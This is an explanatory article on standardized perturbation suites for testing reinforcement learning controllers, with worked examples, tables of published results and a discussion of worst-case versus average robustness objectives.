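# Standardized perturbation suites for testing the robustness of reinforcement learning controllers

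## What is a perturbation suite?

A perturbation suite is a software package for testing whether a controller trained by reinforcement learning still works when conditions change. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The suite takes standard simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and adds specified changes to the body, the physics, the sensors or the commands. Research groups can then test their controllers under the same changes and compare results. The main suites are the Real-World RL suite (2020), the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (2024), Robust-Gymnasium (2025) and RobustRLlib (October 2026).

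### Why a high score is not enough

In the task walker:walk, a simulated two-legged figure earns points for walking, up to 1,000 per episode. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They trained a controller on this task with D4PG, one of the strongest learning algorithms at the time, and it reached a mean score of 983. They then took the trained controllers for this task and three others and changed one physical quantity at a time, such as the length of the walker's thigh or the friction at its contacts with the floor. In many instances the controller failed completely.

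A year earlier, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) had run a similar test in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. Their walker learned with thighs 0.225 metres long, then had to walk without further learning on thighs more than 50% longer (0.35 to 0.4 metres). A controller trained to allow for the worst of three body variants did better than an ordinary controller on all nine tasks.

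Nobody could have predicted such failures from the score of 983, which is an average over episodes with one body and one floor, the *nominal environment*. A gait that depends on the exact length of the leg can score as well there as one that would survive a longer leg, so training does not favour the sturdier gait. Among controllers that all do well in the nominal environment, the score is therefore a poor guide to which of them will cope with a change. *Configuration Path Control* (2022), a study of simulated bipedal walkers, goes further and argues that the return (the total reward) contains no information about performance outside the training conditions. That is a little too strong, since a controller that falls over in the nominal environment will rarely do better elsewhere.

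Several experiments support this. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020), risk-averse and ordinary controllers for Walker2d and two similar tasks performed alike during training, but the risk-averse ones scored higher at every level of added noise. Mankowitz and colleagues also found, on the simpler tasks of balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, that robust and ordinary controllers performed similarly in the nominal environment, but the robust one did better as the perturbation grew. Giving the ordinary controller three times as many training episodes did not help and could even hurt its performance, which they attributed to overfitting to the nominal environment.

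*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) also gives a small example on a physical robot. It compared two walking controllers, one trained in a simulator with floor friction fixed at 1.0 and the other with friction varied between 0.6 and 1.0. The two were nearly indistinguishable on carpet, but the second walked more stably on a wet vinyl sheet.

### States, actions and the simulator

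Reinforcement learning describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each time step, the environment is in a state *s*, which for the walker covers the positions and velocities of its body parts. The agent picks an action *a*, here six torques, one for each hinge. A transition rule *P* gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function *r* returns a number. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

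The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π; "controller" means the same thing. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and what researchers usually want to know is its expected value:

$$J(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where *T* is the number of steps in an episode. (Learning algorithms often give later rewards less weight, by a discount factor, but this changes nothing below.) The formula has two arguments. A nominal score reports *J* for a single transition rule, call it *P*₀, and the trouble with the long-legged walker is that it lives under a different *P*.

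In the standard tasks, the transition rule is a physics simulator, most often MuJoCo, which computes the next positions and velocities from the current ones and the forces applied. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes MuJoCo as a fast engine that compares well with other engines on jointed bodies in contact with their surroundings. The masses, lengths and friction coefficients are values in a model that a program can edit, so a researcher can replace *P*₀ with another transition rule by changing one number.

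Nearly all the tasks in these suites come from two families of MuJoCo tasks. The older family, from OpenAI Gym (2016) and its successor Gymnasium, includes simulated robots such as the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and Walker. Each task has its own scale of return. In *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, the same method scored about 5,200 on Walker and about 94,000 on HumanoidStandup.

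The other family is the DeepMind Control Suite, whose task names have the form walker:walk. According to *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), it has an equivalent for every domain in Gym and adds many more. Returns on every task range from 0 to 1,000. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues note in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) that an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the total cannot exceed 1,000. A raw score of 983 is therefore close to perfect in this family, but in the Gym family it is hard to interpret without knowing the task. The Control Suite is still a standard benchmark in 2026, although the experiments in *V-Simba* (2026) leave out its easy tasks.

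### Where a perturbation can enter

The agent and the simulator form a loop, and something can go wrong at each point in the loop. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts perturbations by where they occur in it.

A *dynamics* perturbation, such as a slippery floor or a longer thigh, changes how the world responds to the same state and executed action. An *observation* perturbation changes what the policy receives. For example, a joint sensor might stick and repeat its last reading for ten steps while the leg keeps moving. An *action* perturbation changes the command before it reaches the motors, for instance by adding random noise to each torque. A *reward* perturbation corrupts the reward signal, for example with noise or bias. A *timing* perturbation delivers signals intact but late, so the motors might carry out a command that the policy issued three steps ago. Chen and colleagues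 add a sixth kind, changes in the meaning or look of the scene, such as a goal in a new place or different lighting. These changes matter most for controllers that work from camera images.

These kinds of perturbation also differ in how they change the control problem. Random actuator noise can be treated as part of the simulator's transition rule, since the policy still picks an action *a* and some distribution over next states follows. The theory of uncertain transition rules therefore covers this noise as well as slippery floors. Faulty sensors make the problem partially observable because the policy no longer receives the true state, so a controller may need some memory of past readings to do well. A corrupted reward can harm a policy only while it is still learning, because a finished policy maps observations to actions without using the reward.

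### The parts of a suite

Every suite contains a *base task*, which is the standard, unmodified control task, and a *perturbation*, which is a specified change to that task. The *perturbation range* is the interval of values that the changed quantity may take. In the Real-World RL suite's experiments, the widest range for the length of the walker's thigh is 0.1 to 0.7 metres. A range can also be a box that covers several quantities at once. The hardest Walker setting of Zouitine and colleagues varies floor friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (the default is 0.7) together with the masses of the torso and the thigh. In the theory of robust decision processes, such a range is called an *uncertainty set*.

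The testing range can differ from the training range. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) varies the length of a walker's torso in its tests, with the nominal value at the centre of the range. One of the comparison methods trains only on the middle half of that range, so the outer quarter on either side appears only in testing.

A *severity level* is a named level of difficulty tied to the size of the perturbation. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use four levels for thigh length. The mildest runs from 0.225 to 0.25 metres, and the most severe covers the full range from 0.1 to 0.7 metres. RobustRLlib labels its levels Q1 to Q4.

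A test needs a fuller description than "a noisy sensor" or "a longer thigh". Chen and colleagues therefore specify each perturbation by its source (where it occurs in the loop), its factor (such as gravity or friction), its mode (such as random, adversarial or a fixed shift), its magnitude, a rule for when to draw new values, a schedule if the severity changes over time, and a random seed to make the draws repeatable. One complete set of entries is a *perturbation configuration*, and their evaluation covers 273 of them.

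The remaining parts of a suite are the *protocol*, which specifies how to train and test, and the *score*, which summarizes the resulting returns so that controllers can be judged. Chen and colleagues, for example, train each method with five random seeds and run 20 test episodes per condition. Choices about the protocol and score can change which controller ranks highest. The whole literature divides over one of these choices, whether the agent learns while the perturbation is present. In a *frozen-policy test*, the perturbation is introduced only after training has ended, so the score measures how well the existing controller copes. If the agent instead learns with the perturbation present, which is called *training under perturbation*, the score measures how well the algorithm can learn the altered task.

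### The worst case and the average

Once there is a range of environments, a controller has many expected returns, one for each transition rule in the range, and someone has to decide how to combine them. The classical answer in robust reinforcement learning is to take the lowest. If 𝒫 is the set of transition rules in the range, the *robust objective* is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi, P)$$

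The chosen policy is the one whose worst result, across all the transition rules in the range, is highest. This is like a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the transition rule. In the static version of the theory, the opponent picks one rule for the whole episode, as with a thigh whose length stays fixed. In the dynamic version, it may pick again at every step, after seeing the state and the action.

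*Domain randomization* has a different aim. It trains the agent on environments whose parameters come at random from the range, usually with equal probability throughout, and maximizes the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}\left[J(\pi, P)\right]$$

where 𝒰 stands for the uniform distribution. Under this objective a disaster in one corner of the range is acceptable if good results elsewhere make up for it.

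An example with invented numbers shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the range contains just three floors, and two walking controllers earn these expected returns on the 0 to 1,000 scale:

| Controller (invented returns) | Slippery floor | Normal floor | High-grip floor | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 980 | 940 | 740 | 300 |
| B | 600 | 700 | 680 | 660 | 600 |

Controller A has the higher nominal return and the higher mean, so it ranks first under domain randomization's objective, but Controller B scores 600 to A's 300 under the robust objective. The better choice depends on how harmful a fall is and how often the floor is wet, and neither objective accounts for the harm of a fall unless the reward already does.

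Both verdicts also depend on the choice of range. Without the slippery floor, A has the higher lowest return as well, 940 to 680. If we add a fourth floor so slick that both controllers fall immediately and score 20, they tie on the robust objective. The average also depends on how often each floor is drawn. If slippery floors make up more than about 47 per cent of the draws, and the other two share the rest equally, B has the higher mean too.

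Such reversals happen with real controllers. Zouitine and colleagues compared domain randomization with M2TD3, a method that trains against the worst case, on an Ant whose torso and two front legs varied in mass. They scaled the scores so that an ordinary controller with no robustness training gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. Domain randomization scored only 0.06 on worst-case return but 1.65 on average return, and both gaps from M2TD3 are large compared with the variation between training runs. The order also reverses on Walker, but the spreads overlap there, so the evidence is much weaker.

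## How was robustness tested before and alongside the main suites?

Shared tests of robustness are older than deep reinforcement learning. By 1990, control engineers had several competing methods for designing controllers that tolerate errors in the model of a machine. At that year's American Control Conference, Bong Wie and Dennis Bernstein posed a small problem on which anyone could test these methods.

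### Two masses and a spring

Two bodies slide without friction along a line, with a spring between them. The motor pushes the first body, but the sensor measures only the position of the second. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two positions, the bodies (the *plant*, in control engineers' language) obey

$$m_1\ddot{x}_1 = -k(x_1 - x_2) + u, \qquad m_2\ddot{x}_2 = k(x_1 - x_2) + w$$

where *u* is the controller's force, *w* is a disturbance and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. Both masses and the stiffness are nominally 1, but the designer knows only that *k* lies between 0.5 and 2. In the basic version of the problem, a single controller has to keep the motion stable for every stiffness in that range. At the nominal stiffness, the second body also has to settle within about 15 seconds of a sharp knock. The controller should be simple, use modest force and tolerate a noisy sensor.

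The spring makes this harder because it lets the bodies swing against each other. With unit masses, they swing at √(2*k*) radians per second, and because the stiffness *k* is uncertain, this frequency can be anywhere from 1 to 2. A push timed to damp the swing at one frequency may amplify it at another.

The most obvious controller fails altogether. Suppose it pushes back in proportion to the position and velocity of the second body, so that *u* = −*ax*₂ − *bẋ*₂. Eliminating *x*₁ from the two equations, with no disturbance, gives a condition on the rates *s* at which the motion can grow or decay:

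$$s^4 + 2k s^2 + k b\, s + k a = 0$$

The motion dies out only if all four roots have negative real parts. The equation has no *s*³ term, so the roots add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. Therefore, whatever the stiffness, no choice of *a* and *b* makes the motion die out, and a successful controller needs some memory of past measurements.

In *Robustness of solutions to a benchmark control problem*, Stengel and Marrison compared ten controllers that engineers had designed for the problem by methods ranging from game theory to constrained optimization. The controllers were of second to eighth order, meaning they had between two and eight internal variables as memory. Stengel and Marrison used stochastic robustness analysis, drawing the uncertain parameters at random and estimating how often each controller became unstable or performed badly. Two ways of judging a controller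 over a range were therefore already in use. The original requirement is worst-case, since a controller fails if it is unstable at even one stiffness in the range, while Stengel and Marrison estimated a probability over the whole range.

In *Robust Control for a Noncolocated Spring-Mass System*, Braatz and Morari write that the spring-mass problem captures many features of vibration control in aircraft and space structures. They used a design method that deals directly with parameter variation, but it produced high-order controllers that they then had to simplify.

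A perturbation suite for reinforcement learning has much the same structure, since it fixes the plant and the range and leaves the choice of controller open. An engineer can calculate whether a system of two linear equations with a linear controller is stable at a given stiffness, but there is usually no such calculation for a neural network that drives a walker whose feet keep hitting and leaving the floor, so researchers have to test it by running episodes.

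### An early common test for reinforcement learning

In 2018, reinforcement learning had no shared test problem like the spring problem. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complained that each paper used its own tasks, variations and procedures. One paper moved the paddle and obstacles in the Atari game Breakout, another altered the bodies of two simulated robots, and another moved the goal in a maze. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (2017), which trains a controller against an opponent that tries to destabilize it, was also tested in its own locomotion experiments.

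Packer and colleagues built a common test from six tasks: the classic control problems CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum, and the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each task has two or three adjustable physical parameters and comes in Deterministic, Random and Extreme versions. In Hopper, for example, the Deterministic version fixes joint friction at 0.8. The Random version draws it for each episode from the interval 0.5 to 1.1, and the Extreme version draws it from either side of that interval, 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4. Motor power and torso density vary in the same way at the same time. They set the ranges by hand so that a controller trained on the defaults would struggle in Random and fail in Extreme.

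The Extreme version draws every parameter from outside its Random interval, so none of its environments is unusual in only one respect. A Hopper with very slippery joints but an ordinary torso appears in neither version, although in practice a single worn part seems at least as likely as a change in every parameter at once.

They compared two general-purpose learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two add-ons meant to help a controller cope with change. *EPOpt* runs 100 episodes in randomly drawn environments and, after a warm-up period, learns only from the worst tenth. Its objective therefore lies between the average performance that domain randomization maximizes and the worst-case performance that the robust objective maximizes. *RL²* uses a recurrent network and keeps its memory across two episodes in the same environment so that the agent can adapt to that environment.

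The score was the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres. Packer and colleagues preferred this measure to return because a heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, and therefore its reward, even when it walks just as far. In the table below, "default" means training and testing on Deterministic, and "interpolation" means training and testing on Random. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: trained on Deterministic and tested on Random, trained on Deterministic and tested on Extreme, and trained on Random and tested on Extreme. The figures are averages over the six tasks.

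| Method | Network | Default (%) | Interpolation (%) | Extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalize better than the specialized ones. I would be wary of repeating that without the table.

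EPOpt with PPO has the best interpolation score and beats plain PPO on all three measures. A2C is the only plain algorithm that beats it on any measure. It does so on extrapolation, where the two algorithms' spreads over five runs overlap.

The very low scores mostly reflect a failure to learn the task. EPOpt with A2C reached the goal in only about 2% of episodes in the unchanged environment it had trained on, so there was little performance for a perturbation to reduce. RL²'s recurrent network may have lowered its scores, since plain PPO also fell to 27% in the default setting when it used one.

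EPOpt's effect also depended on the type of task. It improved PPO on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the actions are continuous forces, but made it worse on the three tasks with a few discrete actions. On Hopper, plain PPO fell from 86% in the default setting to 40% on interpolation and 10% on extrapolation, and EPOpt nearly doubled the interpolation figure. The simulated robots in the later suites also take continuous actions, so the study is weak evidence that learning from the worst cases could help them too.

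The plain algorithms got their interpolation scores by training on the Random version, which is domain randomization. When the same algorithms trained only on the default settings, their success usually dropped sharply in Random and further in Extreme. The specialized methods therefore had trouble beating domain randomization, a much stronger baseline than training in a single environment.

### The habit of one paper, one test

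Researchers kept using their own tests even after a common test was available. The longer-thigh test of Mankowitz and colleagues and the 2020 noise test on Walker2d each favoured the method that its own authors had proposed. The two results cannot show which method is more robust, because the tests used different perturbations and different scales.

Moos and colleagues (2022), in the review *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods into four families by what they guard against: changes in transitions and rewards, outside disturbances, altered actions, or altered observations. This variety helps explain the private tests. Someone who designs a method for unreliable motors will naturally test it with unreliable motors, and the method may look good for that reason alone. Zouitine and colleagues cite the review on the field's need for reproducible and comparable results, which they give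 as their reason for building their own suite.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) were still complaining in *Robust Gymnasium* that researchers often evaluate robust policies in "distinct, one-off environments". Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *OmniPiano* about a list of papers from 2016 to 2023.

### Changing the picture, the context or the limits

Other groups were building shared tests at about the same time as the Real-World RL suite, and they chose different things to change.

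*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changes the camera images from which the agent learns in six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, but leaves the physics unchanged. It can replace the background with video, shift the colours of objects and move the camera. A number between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the colour and camera changes. At the easy level, 0.1, each camera angle can vary by up to 9 degrees and the backgrounds come from four videos. The medium level doubles these figures. The changes can stay fixed for an episode or continue while the agent acts.

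Stone and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, each with random cropping of the training images. On the ordinary benchmark, without distractions, the two were about equal, with mean returns of 836 and 820 out of 1,000. Easy, fixed distractions during both training and testing separated them, reducing SAC's return to 182 and QT-Opt's to 317. With medium-level, moving distractions, they scored 89 and 103, barely better than a controller whose camera faced backwards.

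The distractions also did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. With easy, moving distractions, QT-Opt kept 80% of its undistracted score when only the camera moved, 97% when only the colours changed and 87% when only the background changed. If these losses multiplied, it would keep 68% with all three, but it kept 42%. The combined loss was larger than predicted for every algorithm and level in the comparison, which is a reason to distrust predictions based on testing one perturbation at a time.

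Stone and colleagues also tested frozen controllers that had trained only on clean images. The best of these lost half their score at a camera setting of 0.2 or a colour setting of 0.6. Blending in a background video at a weight below 0.1 had the same effect. Training with varied backgrounds helped a good deal, up to a point, but training with colour changes helped little.

CARL, a library from 2021, varies physical parameters such as gravity or the length of a pendulum. It treats them as a *context*, and the experimenter decides whether the agent also observes it. The right action can depend on the context. For example, a motor holding a uniform 1-kilogram rod still at 10 degrees from upright needs a torque of about 0.85 newton-metres if the rod is 1 metre long, and about 1.28 if it is 1.5 metres long. An agent that observes only the angle and speed has to apply the same torque in both cases,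 unless it has a memory and can work out the length from how the rod responded a moment earlier.

RL² tries to adapt to an environment's hidden parameters, and in the experiments of Packer and colleagues it clearly succeeded only on Pendulum. Combined with A2C, it reached the goal there in 99.8% of episodes on interpolation and 81.8% on extrapolation. But they saw no clear advantage over the plain algorithms in the cases where RL² worked. Hiding the parameters makes a task harder in principle, but how much harder depends on how widely they vary. The pendulum's length varied by only a quarter in either direction, so a compromise torque, corrected many times a second, may have been good enough.

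safe-control-gym, also from 2021, combines disturbances with safety constraints. Its tasks are to balance a pole on a cart and to fly simplified quadrotors. The experimenter can disturb the observations, the actions or the motion itself, and can set limits that the controller must respect. It also supplies the equations of motion, so that methods from control engineering can compete with reinforcement learning on the same task. The limits catch a kind of failure that return can hide. After a strong push, a controller might keep the pole upright by driving the cart past the end of its permitted track. If the reward counts only the angle of the pole, that is a perfect episode, whereas a constraint records it as a violation.

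### Muscles and piano-playing hands

By 2026, benchmarks for particular kinds of body included perturbation tests. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 22 tasks, from standing to climbing stairs, for a simulated human body with 416 muscles. After training, it adds random noise to the muscle commands or the observations, or changes the strength of the muscles. The strength test multiplies each muscle's maximum force by its own random factor, which stays fixed for the episode. At a setting of ±10%, every factor lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

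The clearest result comes from running. DynSyn-SAC, an algorithm that groups related muscles and controls them together, was the best runner of the four methods in the full comparison. Its success rates, in per cent, were:

| Perturbation, from none to strongest | None | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command noise (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20) | 96 | 94 | 84 | 70 | 68 |
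| Observation noise (0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10) | 96 | 94 | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| Muscle strength (±5%, ±10%, ±15%, ±20%) | 96 | 88 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The runner copes with fairly heavy noise but collapses when its muscles are up to 10% stronger or weaker than in training. One likely reason is that noise changes at every step and partly cancels out, while a weak muscle stays weak for the whole run. A controller trained with SAC had the opposite weakness, staying upright in every episode at all the strength settings but in none at the smallest level of observation noise. Testing either controller only on the perturbation it handles well would have made it look far more robust than it is.

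Ou and colleagues summarize robustness as the area under the curve of success against perturbation size, scaled from 0 to 100. On this measure DepRL, which explores muscle movements in a more structured way, scored 43.7 and DynSyn-SAC scored 41.6, although DynSyn-SAC had the higher mean success rate in the training environment, 52% to 48%. The gap is small, and they do not claim it is statistically reliable. The area also mixes skill with robustness, so a controller that succeeds half the time at every perturbation size scores 50, as does one whose success rate falls steadily from 100% to 0%.

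OmniPiano uses one to five robotic hands at a simulated piano instead of a walking body. Its robustness tests can perturb the actions, observations, rewards, gravity, friction between fingertips and keys, and starting position of each hand, each at a low, medium or high level. Xu and colleagues tested PPO and found that perturbing the actions and starting positions did the most harm, while changing friction and gravity generally did less.

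That ordering depends on how large each change is. The high level for gravity is a change of 1.5 metres per second squared, about 15% of the normal value. The high level for starting position includes an offset of 50 millimetres. A white piano key is about 23.5 millimetres wide, so an offset of that size along the keyboard would put a hand two keys out of place. A fairer comparison would need a common measure of the changes' severity.

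Xu and colleagues also compared five algorithms on a two-hand piece, adding random noise to the actions in one experiment and to the rewards in another. SAC has no special protection against perturbations, but it and A2P-SAC, a version trained against disturbed actions, did better than PPO and two methods designed for changing or uncertain dynamics. A plain algorithm was still hard to beat eight years after Packer and colleagues' paper, although this evidence comes from only two experiments on one piece of music.

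Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the earlier preference for success rates over return. Two agents shared control of four hands, and noise was added to their observations of the hands and keys. The return hardly changed, but the F1 score, which combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that were pressed, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. OmniPiano also rewards agents for keeping fingertips close to the right keys and for saving energy, so they can probably collect much of the reward while playing the wrong notes.

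## What does the Real-World RL suite change, and how did agents fare?

The Real-World RL suite began as a list of reasons why reinforcement learning did well in simulators but rarely ran real machines. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, described nine obstacles and illustrated them on a modified task from the DeepMind Control Suite. In March 2020 they and four colleagues at Google and DeepMind released code for simulating the obstacles, Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020), along with the paper that reported the walker's score of 983. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, the journal version of that paper, list the obstacles in this order:

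1. The agent has to learn on the live system from few samples.
2. Actuators, sensors or rewards respond late, sometimes by an unknown amount.
3. There are many state variables and many possible actions.
4. The system has limits that the agent should never, or only rarely, break.
5. The agent cannot observe everything that matters, so the system seems to drift or to behave at random.
6. The reward combines several objectives, or its designers specified it badly.
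7. The agent has to choose its actions quickly.
8. The agent has to learn from fixed logs that another controller recorded.
9. Operators want to understand why the controller acts as it does.

Wear is a common reason an agent cannot observe everything. If a pump loses efficiency or a joint loosens and no sensor measures the change, a controller that used to work well gradually gets worse. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that hidden differences can look like randomness, for instance when one controller runs many robots that each behave a little differently.

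Delayed signals and hidden wear are perturbations in the sense used here, but learning from logs is a requirement on the training method, and explaining a controller is a separate problem. In *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) write that the suite supports experiments on every obstacle except explainability, which they found too abstract to define easily. For learning from logs, TensorFlow's catalogue has 40 datasets recorded from partly trained agents, some on undisturbed tasks and some on the easiest level of the suite's combined benchmark.

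Testing these obstacles in a simulator is somewhat at odds with one of the original complaints, that real systems rarely have a good simulator. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold claim only that the suite lets researchers find basic weaknesses in an algorithm without slow and expensive experiments on a physical machine. They expect further problems when a controller moves from simulation to the real world.

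### How the wrappers work

The suite covers eight Control Suite tasks, and its published experiments use four. In cartpole:swingup, the agent swings a pole upright on a moving cart and keeps it there. In walker:walk, quadruped:walk and humanoid:walk, it walks with a two-legged, four-legged or human-like body.

Each perturbation is a *wrapper*, a layer of code around the base task that intercepts signals between the agent and the simulator or edits the simulator's model. A researcher can delay every command to the cart-pole by 20 steps by adding one argument when loading the task, without changing the rest of the experiment. Several wrappers can be active at once.

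The delay wrapper holds signals in a queue. With an action delay of three steps, a command that the policy issues at step 10 reaches the motors at step 13. If observations are also three steps late, the policy chose that command from a reading taken at step 7, so the motors are responding to a situation six steps old. Six steps last 0.15 seconds for the walker, whose controller acts 40 times a second, and 0.06 seconds for the cart-pole, which runs at 100 steps a second. Rewards can arrive late too, which makes it harder for the agent to work out which action earned them.

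Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero to each command or sensor reading, with a new number at every step. The user sets the curve's standard deviation. Control Suite commands run from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.1 is a small disturbance, while 1 is as large as the strongest command.

Two other wrappers imitate faulty sensors. A *dropped* sensor reads zero for a set number of steps, while a *stuck* sensor repeats its last reading. The researcher also sets the probability that each fault begins. A stuck sensor may be harder to detect, because its output was correct a moment ago and still looks plausible.

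Action repetition applies the same command for several steps, as might happen if a computer were too slow to run the policy at every step. Another wrapper adds dummy numbers to the observation. This makes the body no harder to control in principle, but the agent has to learn which inputs to ignore.

Safety constraints record whether the agent has broken a limit, without changing the system's motion. On the cart-pole, for example, one constraint limits how fast the pole may turn in part of its swing. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had proposed in 2019 that researchers count the violations of each limit separately as well as in total. Even a low total could come from the controller repeatedly breaking one limit.

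The suite can also change the physics between episodes, such as the size of the walker's head or the friction of the floor. Under a *uniform* schedule, it draws each new value at random from a range, so training this way is domain randomization. Under a *cyclic* schedule, the value moves gradually in one direction and then returns to its starting point, like a part that wears out and is repaired. Consecutive episodes are therefore similar, and an agent that keeps learning may be able to adapt to the drift.

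### One perturbation at a time

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. D4PG trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their returns, then adjusts the first towards actions with higher estimated returns. DMPO samples several actions, weights them by their estimated value and trains the policy to favour the better ones. Both were among the best algorithms on the undisturbed Control Suite. They work quite differently, so a weakness they share is less likely to come from the design of just one of them.

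Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes, or about 30 million steps, with five random seeds. Its score was the mean return over the last 100 episodes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues left out SAC and PPO because they felt the extra insight would not justify the environmental impact of thousands more experiments.

In nearly all of these experiments, the perturbation was present throughout training, and the score came from the policy while it was still learning. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose this setup because a real system has no separate copy for training. The main exception was the test of finished D4PG controllers described earlier. In the other experiments, a low score might mean that the agent never learned the skill.

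The agents were also at a disadvantage because Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tuned their learning settings, such as the size of each update, on the undisturbed tasks. Those settings may work badly when rewards are late and readings are noisy. Both algorithms are good, and they might have scored higher with some retuning.

The Real-World RL suite also includes a benchmark that combines many perturbations, calibrated using the single-perturbation results. Its settings suggest what the agents found difficult. The easiest level delays actions and observations by 3 steps but rewards by 10. That difference makes sense because a late reward slows learning but leaves the policy with up-to-date information about the body.

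### All the perturbations together

The combined benchmark has three levels. These are the settings other than the physical ones:

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of actions, in steps | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Delay of observations, in steps | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Delay of rewards, in steps | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Noise on actions (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Noise on observations (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
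| Dropped sensors: chance of a fault, and its length in steps | 1%, 5 | 5%, 10 | 10%, 20 |
| Stuck sensors: chance of a fault, and its length in steps | 1%, 5 | 5%, 10 | 10%, 20 |
| Action repetition, in steps | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Dummy observations | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Each level also varies a physical quantity, such as the length of the walker's thigh, from episode to episode. The suite's designers chose the range to make learning difficult for leading algorithms.

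The difficulty levels differ more than they appear to. If a working sensor has a 1% chance of dropping out at each step and then stays out for 5 steps, as at Easy, it will be out about 5% of the time. This rises to about a third of the time at Medium and two-thirds at Hard. Sensors also get stuck at the same rates. If the two faults are independent, a given sensor is free of both about 90% of the time at Easy, 44% at Medium and 11% at Hard, and its readings are still delayed and noisy.

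The Hard setting also adds enough noise to the commands to reverse the direction of a full-strength command about 16% of the time. The action and observation delays total 18 steps, or 0.45 seconds for the walker, which is a long time to wait for a correction when it is falling over.

D4PG and DMPO earned these mean returns, out of a possible 1,000:

| Task | D4PG, Easy | D4PG, Medium | D4PG, Hard | DMPO, Easy | DMPO, Medium | DMPO, Hard |
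|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole:swingup | 482 | 175 | 108 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| walker:walk | 514 | 75 | 60 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| quadruped:walk | 788 | 268 | 281 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
| humanoid:walk | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Without perturbations, D4PG scored 983 on walker:walk and 934 on humanoid:walk. At the Easy level, its return fell by almost half on walker:walk and by about nine-tenths on humanoid:walk. DMPO's return on humanoid:walk fell from 788 to 1.3 at the same level.

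Medium and Hard are difficult to tell apart by score on three of the four tasks. On the quadruped, D4PG scored slightly higher at Hard than at Medium, 281 to 268, although a gap that small over five seeds means very little. On the walker, DMPO's two scores differ by less than 2 points.

The Control Suite's reward rules help explain this. In walker:walk, a figure that stands upright without moving forward earns a sixth of the maximum, or about 167 points per episode. Both agents scored less than half of that at Medium, so they probably weren't standing most of the time. The humanoid task has a similar rule, and a score of about 1 means that the body was on the floor for nearly the whole episode. A quadruped can earn about half the maximum by standing upright and still, which is more than either of D4PG's scores. Medium and Hard look alike because the agents had already failed at Medium, so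 their scores could not fall much further.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues emphasize that the agents fail quickly even when the perturbation along each dimension is mild. Small, separate losses could explain the walker's result at Easy. Easy combines about ten changes, and ten losses of just over 6% each would together remove almost half of the return. The result therefore doesn't show that the perturbations reinforce each other, as the camera distractions did in the experiments of Stone and colleagues.

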